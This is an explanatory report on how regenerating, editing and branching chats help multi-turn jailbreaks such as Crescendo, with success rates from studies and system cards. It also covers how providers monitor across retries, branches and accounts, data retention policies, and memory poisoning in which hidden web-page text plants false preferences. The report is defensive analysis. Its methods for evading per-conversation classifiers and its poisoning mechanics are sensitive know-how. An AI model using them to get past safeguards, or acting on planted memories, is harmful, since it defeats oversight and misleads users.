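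The difference between 42% and 50% is only four requests, and the manual reading relied on one person's judgment. Nguyen and colleagues also don't determine how much of the increase reflects real compliance and how much comes from odd replies that the judge misclassified. Their experiment is good evidence that a single refusal proves little. But it gives only a rough idea of how much regeneration helps, and it used Llama 2, which is an old model.

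The number of tries can change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, a jailbreak that hides the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, while a method that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five replies per request, the fiction method rose to 66% and the rewriting method fell to 16%. The rewriting method also had one starting point in this comparison instead of five, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal.

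Stricter judges don't remove the problem entirely. Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% and 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind human check of replies from one model, only 14% of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the second's. The check also found harm in 3% of the replies that both judges had passed. Since the judges passed more than 90% of all replies, they may have missed more harmful ones than they caught.

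Hughes and colleagues had people review the replies that the judge flagged as successes. This removes false successes but can make the success rate look too low, because their process stopped trying a request once the judge reported a success, even a false one. They think this explains why some of their curves flattened at high numbers of tries. FAR.AI's two-judge rule makes it less likely that one judge's mistakes explain DeepSeek-R1's 83% under plain repetition.

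### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Some AI companies publish success rates for repeated attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a rate of 17.8% after 1 attempt and 78.6% after 200 when the model operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

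These tests show how badly the success rate per attempt can predict the result of many attempts. They don't show how much a user gains by regenerating a reply, because they mostly measure prompt injection by an outsider and the attempts use different attack texts. The table compares their results with what the formula would give if every case were equally hard. It also includes the fiction jailbreak on Vicuna, where the attacker did draw new replies to the same prompt.

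| Test | Success per try | Tries | Cases with at least one success | If all cases had the same odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 7% (1 of 14) | 66% |
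| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% (7 of 40) | 45% |
| Vicuna, fiction jailbreak | 32% | 5 | 66% | 85% |

Every result is below the equal-odds figure, some by a wide margin. The most extreme is the Opus 5 row, from Anthropic's July 2026 card, which represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. The average success rate of 0.54% doesn't describe any single scenario, because all the successes were in one scenario, where about one in 13 attempts succeeded, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13.

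By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.5 because its newer models were scoring close to the maximum. On the replacement, Anthropic reports results for up to 15 attempts. According to the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks on that model succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The lowest rate for another company's model after 15 attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These figures depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. The rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed the testing conditions.

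Other companies publish less about repeated attempts. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, with no breakdown by number of attempts, and that Google and Meta published no multi-attempt results either.

Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known target, partly because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Its tests suggest that a better attack can help more than extra tries. Gray Swan's older automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning turned on. It succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, and at least once in 7 scenarios. A newer version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.5% of attempts, and at least once in 36 scenarios, with the same number of tries.

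## What do editing and branching add to a multi-turn attack?

Regenerating a reply helps an attacker whose whole request fits in one message. Many jailbreaks instead build up over several messages, and a refusal partway through can waste the earlier progress. An edit or branch button lets the attacker remove the refusal and keep the replies that came before it.

### How the gradual attack works

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers developed and describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024). The attacker opens with a harmless question and asks for a little more each time. Each request refers back to what the model has just written, so the attacker rarely has to state the harmful goal. To get an article full of misinformation, for example, an attacker might ask what worries people about a subject, then ask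 for quotations expressing one of those worries, then ask the model to combine them.

The team measured how earlier turns affected Llama-2-70B's response to a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They compared the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" with the probability that it would begin with "I", as this model's refusals usually do. The success rate was 99.9% after one question about the history of swearing and another about the history of the word, but 17.3% without the first question. When the last message named the word instead of calling it "it", the rate fell below 1%, even with both earlier questions in place. This is one example on an old model, and it considers only the first word of the reply, but the differences are large. Someone who can edit a conversation can change both the earlier questions and the wording of the last message.

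Russinovich and colleagues first ran the attack by hand, making up to four attempts at each task. In most of these attempts, they edited a refused question and sent it again, which ChatGPT and Gemini allow. If a product had no edit feature, they started a new chat. The attack worked on 69 of 70 combinations of system and task, although Gemini's output filter was triggered on two of them.

In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the questions and a judge model checks each reply for a refusal. If it finds one, the attack deletes the question from the target's history, leaves out the refusal, and tries a different question. It can do this up to ten times in a run. Russinovich and colleagues compare the deletion to regenerating or editing a question in ChatGPT. On 50 AdvBench requests, runs against GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time on average, and at least one of ten runs succeeded for 98% of the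 requests. Microsoft includes the attack in a free testing tool, with default limits of ten deletions and ten turns.

ChatGPT's current limit on editing wouldn't prevent a backtracking attack, because the refused question is always the latest message.

### Retrying a step or starting over

A simple example shows how much an attacker could save. Suppose an attack has five steps, the model accepts each with probability 0.3, and any refusal spoils the conversation. An attacker who can't edit has to start a new chat after every refusal. The chance of getting through all five steps in one chat is 0.3⁵, or 0.243%, so the attacker needs about 412 chats on average. Most of them end at the first or second message. With *n* steps and probability *p*, the average number of messages is

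(1 − *p*^*n*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*n*)

which is about 586 here. An attacker who can delete the refusal and try again from the same point needs an average of 1/*p* messages per step, or *n*/*p* in total. That is about 17.

The gap widens quickly as the attack gets longer. With ten steps, starting over takes about 242,000 messages and retrying takes 33. Editing helps less when refusals are rare. If the model accepts each step 90% of the time, a five-step attack takes about seven messages without editing and between five and six with it.

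Limiting retries reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If the attacker can delete at most ten refusals, as in Crescendo's tool, the five-step attack succeeds 48% of the time and never takes more than 15 messages. An attacker who starts over after each refusal has a 2% chance of succeeding within 15 messages.

The example assumes that tries are independent and that *p* never changes. Real conversations break both assumptions. In the swearing test, the chance of success depended heavily on what the model had already answered. Rephrasing a question changes its chance of success, and an attacker may learn something from each refusal. But a refusal may also mean that almost any wording will fail at that point in the conversation.

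In that case, going back further than one message can help. Suppose the third reply has lowered the model's chance of accepting the fourth step to 1%. Retrying the fourth step would take 100 messages on average. If a different third reply would restore the original odds, regenerating that reply and then retrying the fourth step would take about seven. A branch button makes this easy and keeps the old version in case the new one is worse.

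*Tempest* (2025) automates this kind of branching. It builds a tree of conversations by writing several possible next messages at each point. The program scores how far each of the target's replies went toward complying and continues only from the most promising ones. In later messages, it also reuses small pieces of harmful information from partial answers. The search stops when it reaches a set number of turns or runs out of branches.

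Some multi-turn attacks never rewind the conversation, because an attack can sometimes still succeed after a refusal. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, offers five attack strategies for testing those agents. Only Crescendo rewinds the target's conversation, while the other four just add messages.

### Do more retries help?

Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo against GPT-4 on 15 tasks, with a limit of zero, five or ten deletions. How much the deletions helped depended on the task. The attack always produced a blog post about Joe Biden's supposed cognitive decline, even with no deletions, but a white nationalist manifesto was hard to get without them. Allowing 20 rounds of conversation instead of ten partly made up for having fewer deletions.

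Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks under common limits. They divided each attack into five components that they could swap between attacks:

- the strategy, which sets the general course of the conversation;
- prompt generation, which writes the messages;
- prompt refinement, which rewrites a message that failed;
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, go back, start over or stop;
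- the evaluation function, which judges the replies.

They tested each attack on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The larger one allowed up to 50 messages per request and kept each attack's usual search methods. The smaller one allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Both limited the conversation itself to five turns. The table gives the results on GPT-5, first as scored by each attack's own judge and then counting only the successes that three different judges agreed on.

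| Attack | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, three judges | 10 messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack plans questions that move closer in meaning to the harmful goal, and it can back up repeatedly when a reply leads away from that goal. Its success rate fell by nearly half under the smaller budget, whichever judging method was used. The success rates of ActorBreaker and X-Teaming also fell a lot, but the option they lost was starting again with another plan after a failure, which any user can do by opening a new chat.

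Crescendo's success rate on GPT-5 barely changed with the smaller budget. The larger budget allowed ten retries per turn, while the smaller one allowed at most five for the whole conversation if Crescendo used all five turns. In the five-step example, the same cut would reduce the success rate from about 90% to 15% at most, so the example is a poor model of these results. The rate more likely held steady because requests differ greatly in difficulty, as they do with plain regeneration.

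This comparison doesn't isolate the value of editing, because even the smaller budget allowed three retries per turn. An attacker with one or two retries may already have most of the benefit. In another test, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced one component at a time, with GPT-4o as the target. Replacing prompt generation made the most difference, and replacing flow control brought moderate gains. But every version could retry a message, and they had replaced Chain of Attack's backtracking with simple retrying so that its parts would fit the other attacks. The test therefore shows how much it matters when an attacker retries, but not how much an attacker gains from being able to retry at all.

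The rules for retrying seem to matter somewhat. Crescendo's flow control retries only after a refusal. X-Teaming's also retries when a reply scores no better than the best one so far, so it replaces polite but useless answers too. An attack combining Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5 it succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. But it did worse than plain Crescendo on the two Claude models. It also changed Crescendo's refinement method, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to flow control.

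### Does a refusal make the next one likelier?

Editing gives the attacker another try and removes the refusal from the model's context. Removing it helps only if the refusal would have made the model less likely to comply.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports that, across several languages and six models, its attack succeeded within five turns in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.6% of those where the first reply was a refusal. The paper attributes this difference to the refusal staying in the context. But the requests that a model refuses immediately are probably also the hardest to get it to answer, and they might have failed without the earlier refusal in the context too.

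GRAF, the attack that removes refusals and safety warnings from the history, provides a better comparison. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested it with and without these removals on 50 HarmBench requests. When the model refuses a question, the attack rewrites the question up to three times. If the model still refuses, the attack drops the exchange and moves on to the next question. When the model answers, the attack deletes any warnings and edits the remaining text so that it reads smoothly, then sends the answer back as history.

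Cleaning the history raised the success rate of a planned list of questions from 34% to 48% on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points on four other models and lowered it by 2 points on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each request counts for 2 points, so the smaller changes could easily be chance. Rewriting all the remaining questions after each reply helped more than cleaning the history on five of the six models, and raised the rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 74%. When the attack already rewrote its questions this way, cleaning the history added another 2 to 6 points on five models and 14 on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

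The test changed refusals and warnings together, so it can't show the effect of either alone. This matters for ordinary chat apps, where a user can delete a refused exchange but can't forge the turns needed to remove the warnings.

Results for multi-turn attacks also vary widely between studies. Tang and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded on 9% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues reported 74% to 79% on the same model with a somewhat smaller set of requests. The two teams used different judges and different models to write Crescendo's messages, and Tang's team counted only replies with the highest possible harm score as successes. This gap is far larger than any effect of cleaning the history, so only comparisons within one study are useful here.

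*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the best test on current models. Door-in-the-face is a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, gets turned down, then asks for less. Jordan used 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular criticism. Jordan asked each of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google every question ten times in an empty conversation, and ten times after each of several kinds of earlier exchange.

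An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic lowered compliance by 12 to 31 percentage points on five models, but raised it by 17 points on Claude Opus 5 and by 11 on Opus 4.5. When the model had just refused a more extreme version of the same question, compliance rose from 29% to 66% on Opus 5 and fell from 25% to 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For these questions, deleting the refusal would help an attacker on Gemini and hurt one on Opus 5.

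Compliance also fell when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject. This happened on all nine models, with an average drop of about 18 points, so some of the drop after a refusal may come from having any earlier exchange at all. The result seems to conflict with Crescendo, where harmless questions make the model more likely to comply later. But Crescendo's questions build toward the goal and refer to the model's answers, while Jordan's warm-up question only shared a subject with the request.

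Opinions about institutions differ greatly from what jailbreakers usually want, so Jordan ran a second test on six models with requests from public benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request, and Opus 5 became 13 points less compliant. An attacker making requests like these probably has little reason to leave the refusal in the conversation.

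Changing what a message asks for can matter much more than removing the refusal from the history. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that a model had sometimes refused and had them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them on all four tries. An explanation is less useful to an attacker than instructions, but a gradual attack can start with one.

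Honest developers sometimes have to delete refusals too. When one of Anthropic's automated filters stops a reply partway through, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the filter, or to clear the whole history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. An attacker would make the same edit as a developer whose customer hit the filter by accident.

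### What the attacker remembers

An attacker who deletes a refusal from the model's history still remembers it. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of deletion and memory separately in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. In their automated attack, a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how much harmful content it contains. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the target's conversation, and another model updates a short summary for the attacker with what it tried and why it failed.

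The researchers then removed parts of this design. Each version had five runs per request and could send up to 20 messages per run, counting deleted ones.

| Failed exchanges in the target's history | What the attacker keeps | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | A summary of what failed and why | 51.1% |
| Deleted | The conversation plus the judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
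| Deleted | The conversation only, with no record of failures | 36.1% |
| Kept | A summary of what failed and why | 35.6% |

Deleting failed attempts from the conversation added about 15 points, but only if the attacker kept a record of them. An attacker that deleted its failures and kept no record did no better than one that left them in the conversation, probably because it kept trying similar messages. A person who edits a chat by hand already has this advantage, because they still remember the refusal. Novikova and colleagues say that earlier attacks gave the attacker and the target the same history, but Crescendo's tool already kept its own list of refused questions.

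This is the closest available test of what deletion adds when the number of messages stays the same, but it has limits. The program deleted any reply that made no progress, so the gain doesn't come from removing refusals alone. The rates average two pairings, GPT-4o with HarmBench requests and Llama-3-8B with Crescendo's 15 tasks, and a change in one of those 15 tasks moves the average by more than three points. The same judge steered the attack and decided whether it had succeeded. Both target models are old.

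The attack's records show that real retries were far from independent, unlike the tries in the five-step example. The program deleted about half of all exchanges, but after a deletion the next message passed the test only 15% to 21% of the time, so one failure was usually followed by another. In most conversations that lasted more than one turn, the program used up its retries and then had to accept replies that made no progress.

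The program's rule for deleting exchanges also wasted some of them. Once a reply had scored above 80 without achieving the goal, almost no later reply could score higher, so the program deleted nearly every exchange that followed. Only 8.7% of these conversations went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. The researchers suggest deleting an exchange only if the score drops to the lowest range, or resetting the target score once it gets too high.

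Novikova and colleagues found a 15-point difference between attackers that had the same message limit and differed only in what they remembered. The number of attempts can't explain this difference, though other researchers have argued that multi-turn jailbreaks work mainly because they give the attacker many attempts. Novikova and colleagues accept that about half of their messages are retries, but the number of attempts also can't explain their result on GPT-4o. A single run of up to 20 messages succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests, while the best of the older attacks they tested reached 15.6% with five runs.

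## Can a provider catch an attack spread over retries and branches?

An attacker can delete a refused message from the model's context, but the provider has already processed that message and may have kept a copy. A provider that logs every retry and abandoned branch, and compares the entries, has far more evidence of an attack than the model does.

### The model's branch and the provider's tree

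Suppose an attack takes three questions, and whenever the model refuses one, the user rewords it or regenerates the reply until the model answers. The tree below shows every request, with the risk score between 0 and 1 that a filter might give its new message.

```
Question 1: answered (0.1)
├── Question 2, first wording: refused (0.5)
├── Question 2, second wording: refused (0.5)
└── Question 2, third wording: answered (0.2)
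    ├── Question 3, first wording: refused (0.5)
    ├── Question 3, first wording again: refused (0.5)
    ├── Question 3, second wording: refused (0.5)
    └── Question 3, third wording: answered (0.2)
```

The provider handled eight requests, and the model refused five of them. The last request contains three questions, two answers and no refusals. A filter that blocks any message scoring above 0.6 would let all eight through. Adding up the scores along each branch doesn't help much, because no branch totals more than 0.8. The whole tree totals 3.0, and its running total would pass 1 at the third request.

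A novelist rewording a murder scene could produce exactly the same tree, so its shape can't prove bad intent.

On a stateless API, the eight requests arrive separately, and nothing marks them as branches of one conversation. But they share the same text up to the point where they split, so a provider could group them by hashing that text. Recognizing a reworded question in a fresh chat requires a looser measure of similarity, which will also match more innocent requests.

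### Classifiers that check a reply in context

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples to recognize dangerous material, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation checked the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, so attackers could divide or disguise harmful content so that neither part looked dangerous alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

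The version meant for production has two stages. A classifier that needs very little compute monitors the model's internal state during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attempts at misuse, so the false-alarm rate could be lower.

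Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight target questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, and one in 198,000 against the production version. These counts are too small to prove an improvement. If the newer versions had been no better than the old pair, testers would still have found two or fewer jailbreaks against the exchange classifier about 21% of the time, and one or none against the production version about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program also broke an intermediate version, though it took them considerable effort and automated tools.

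Still, one success in 198,000 attempts suggests that repetition alone achieves little against this system. Checking the reply in context should also help against gradual attacks like Crescendo. But the classifier checks only the branch the user kept. If the user has deleted five refusals, the classifier doesn't receive them unless the provider supplies them from its log.

### Scores that build up over a conversation

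Other monitors give each message a risk score and combine the scores as the conversation continues. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that averaging is a poor way to combine them. If every message scores 0.3, the average is still 0.3 after twenty messages, and even a weighted average can't exceed the highest single score. The paper's formula starts with the highest score, then adds to it when suspicious messages persist and when they fall into several categories.

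This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. A popular product would still get many false alarms at that rate. If one in 10,000 conversations is an attack, then in a million conversations the formula would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 12,000 harmless conversations. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different collections, so the formula may partly be detecting differences between the collections.

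Giving a detector the user's earlier messages seems to improve detection. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared the same detector with and without them. Including them cut false alarms from 51% of harmless conversations to 22%, and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2%. A product couldn't block 22% of harmless conversations, but a detector like this might be good enough to choose which conversations get a closer check.

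In *THRD* (2026), most attacks had middling risk scores after the first message, but 69% were in the highest range at the second turn and 92% by the fourth. A monitor may therefore need only a few turns to recognize an attack, but it has to keep the evidence from those turns. If it calculates the score from the history the user sends, deleting a message also removes its contribution to the score. To prevent this, the server has to store the score with the account or with the whole tree of branches.

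The cutoff for raising an alarm is hard to set. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) first set a cutoff using a dataset of attacks, and its scoring formula then flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a sample. With a cutoff chosen from a different benchmark, the same formula flagged none of about 1,000 ordinary chats. A second detector in the paper flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of those chats, depending on which version of the benchmark the researchers used to set its cutoff.

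The most discouraging result comes from *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audited a monitor that keeps a running total. The monitor caught 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, the attacks a provider most needs to catch, and flagged 15.1% of 3,474 clean conversations. Attacks made up 42% of all the conversations tested but only 37% of those flagged, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely than average to be an attack.

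### Comparing separate conversations

An attacker who opens a new chat starts with a clean history, and any score tied to the old conversation doesn't carry over. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that providers therefore have to look for misuse across conversations. Its example is job fraud, in which somebody uses a model for each step of applying under a false identity, and no single step has to look criminal.

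*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that groups related activity across sessions and accounts. Over two months, six testers who knew how it worked made more than 100,000 attacks. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as it built up within one conversation. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task into steps, and 82% of 644 sessions in which they tried to corrupt the monitor's information. The researchers used the monitor's failures to improve it, so these rates may not hold against new attackers.

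A monitor's chance of catching an attack made with an edit button depends largely on whether it treats branches as separate sessions or as one long conversation. The test didn't show which of the two results would apply.

*Magnet* (2026) keeps track of what a user has obtained. For each session *j*, a language model checks the assistant's replies against a list of capabilities and produces a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ. The user's total is

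*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

where ∨ means that an entry becomes 1 if it is 1 in any session. Someone who gets a login form in one chat and code for sending email in another has both entries set, and together they could make a phishing kit. They could also make an ordinary website.

Applied to branches, this method would ignore all five refusals in the tree, since a refusal gives the user nothing. It would count a useful answer from a branch the user later abandoned, if the log includes it. That seems right, because a user who has read a reply still has the information after deleting it from the chat. Counting refusals measures how hard the user is trying, so the two methods would complement each other.

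None of this works well if the provider can't tell which requests belong together. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a service that allows retries from identities it can't link has to give up either strong protection or a low rate of refusing honest users. To avoid that choice, the provider needs other information or controls, such as a reliable way to link accounts or permission limited to a particular task.

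### Retry limits and action against accounts

A cap on retries is much simpler. It should help most against attacks that need hundreds of variations, like the random typos Hughes and colleagues used. It would probably help less against a gradual attack such as Crescendo, which worked about as often on GPT-5 even when Zhang and colleagues allowed fewer retries.

The cap also has to apply when the user starts a new chat, so the provider again faces the problem of linking requests. Counting only retries that follow a refusal would at least avoid limiting people who regenerate a reply because it was dull.

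Providers can also warn users and restrict or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes planned monitoring for business customers that would tell OpenAI the type and severity of suspected misuse. OpenAI could use this information to decide on enforcement, and customers could appeal and choose to share evidence. Even when Anthropic has agreed not to store a business customer's conversations, it keeps the results from its safety classifiers to enforce its rules.

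Closing an account stops every branch at once, but many people may use the same account. If a visitor to an online shop tries 200 wordings on its chatbot, all 200 requests reach the model's provider under the account of the shop or its software supplier. Suspending that account would switch off the chatbot for every customer. The account's owner may also be a victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials.

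### When Claude ends the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat in its consumer apps. The announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), describes ending a chat as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive conversations, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks. Anthropic told it not to end a chat when somebody might be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others.

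After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send another message in it. They can start a new chat immediately, or edit or retry an earlier message in the ended chat to create a new branch. Anthropic allowed branching so that people wouldn't lose important long-running conversations.

The feature is therefore a weak barrier to jailbreaks. A user can go back to just before the trouble began and keep all the earlier progress. Closing every branch of the conversation would set an attacker back further, but it would also punish someone Claude misjudged or someone who made one bad request after a month's work.

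Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case Claude has experiences that matter morally, which the company considers highly uncertain, rather than for security. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed apparent distress when users persisted with harmful requests. Letting Claude leave such an exchange serves this purpose even if the user can open another branch. A provider that also wanted a security benefit could leave the branches open, record that Claude had ended one, and watch the others more closely. The announcement doesn't mention doing this.

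### Thirty days of records

A provider can compare requests over time only if it keeps some record of them. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and Claude's replies right after processing, an arrangement called zero data retention. When Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention for it and for Claude Mythos 5, even for these customers. Anthropic's consumer apps already kept conversations.

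Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this reason for storing conversations: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Its examples include Best-of-N jailbreaking, the method Hughes and colleagues tested, as well as espionage and data extortion campaigns. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one after, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

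Many customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. Some hold legally privileged documents or unpublished financial information, and strict rules limit who may read them. OpenAI responded to the same concern on August 19 by previewing Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read the requests. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, and said this can miss risks such as repeated probing of safeguards.

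Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, and the service entered public beta on November 25. It lets a business keep the records in cloud storage the business controls. Automated systems still analyze a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain neither prompts nor replies.

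Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention as the requirement for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible businesses can avoid the requirement by using the new safeguards. Some can also temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to them.

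Giving customers the alerts makes sense when the attacker is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. It helps less when the customer is the attacker, who would then receive the alert. OpenAI's design covers this case better because OpenAI also gets a limited signal.

Strict retention could also send customers elsewhere. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes more companies looking to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. If a company runs such a model on its own machines, the model's developer has no log of retries.

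### People who retry for ordinary reasons

Many legitimate uses look like an attack that depends on repetition. The fiction writers on OpenAI's forum routinely regenerated scenes and rewrote old messages. A developer may run one test prompt hundreds of times to measure a model's reliability, or send thousands of requests that differ only in a customer's name. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which systems that detect people probing a classifier with near-identical inputs may also flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera.

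A provider can reduce these mistakes by considering the subject and the refusals as well as the number of retries. Forty refused questions about nerve agents probably deserve attention, unlike forty versions of a love scene. This approach can still wrongly flag toxicologists, thriller writers and safety testers, who ask about dangerous subjects and get more refusals than most people. A human reviewer can often clear up such a case, and Anthropic says human reviewers remain useful for this, but the reviewer has to read the private conversation.

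A provider can also respond to an alarm proportionately. Running a classifier that uses more compute on the next reply has almost no effect on an innocent user, but closing their account could make them lose months of work. With false-alarm rates like the 11.6% to 22% in some of these tests, an alarm might justify the first response but not the second.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how its monitoring treats regenerated replies and abandoned branches, including whether they count toward a risk score or how many refused retries would prompt a review. Publishing an exact limit would help attackers stay below it, but a company could say whether deleted branches count at all without helping attackers much.

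## How does a planted memory steer later conversations?

The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI describe looks for users who keep trying. An outsider who plants a memory doesn't need to keep trying, because the account's owner brings the memory back just by using the assistant. Suppose the vegetarian cook asks an assistant to summarize a recipe page, and hidden text on the page tells the assistant to remember that this user always shops at a certain grocer. The summary looks normal. Three months later the cook asks where to buy ingredients, and the assistant recommends the grocer as though the cook had chosen it. Causing an assistant to store a false fact or instruction that serves an attacker is called memory poisoning.

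### From one conversation to the next

The attack works only if the assistant writes the false preference into memory, the product retrieves it in a later conversation, and it affects the model's answer. Products differ in how they handle each stage.

In some products, the model writes its own memories by calling a tool. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Other products, such as Mem0, an open-source memory system for developers, use a separate model to extract facts worth keeping from the conversation afterward. That separate model may never receive the recipe page. In the paper's tests, it received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the hidden text first had to get the assistant to repeat the false preference there.

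Later, the product has to choose which memories to give the model. It can include all of them, which is how Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT, or have another model pick the relevant ones. Many systems instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes an embedding *q* for the new question and an embedding *m* for each memory, then scores each pair by cosine similarity:

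sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The retriever returns the *k* memories with the highest scores. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, it returns *k* memories even when none is very relevant to the question.

The product then adds the selected memories to the text the model receives, often in a privileged position. In Pulipaka and colleagues' reconstructions of the products, Claude's memories are inside the system prompt and ChatGPT's are in a separate system message. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore end up among the developer's instructions. Visitors to the vulnerable website chatbots, by contrast, had to alter a web request to put their words there.

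### Multiplying the stages

The chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is a product of conditional rates:

*P*(success) = *P*(written) × *P*(retrieved | written) × *P*(used | written and retrieved)

In one set of 100 memories that an attacker tried to plant, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 saved 94. When a later conversation touched on the same subject, the retrieval step found 90 of those 94 (95.7%), but only 41 of the 90 (45.6%) affected the model's answers. Most of the failures came at this last stage.

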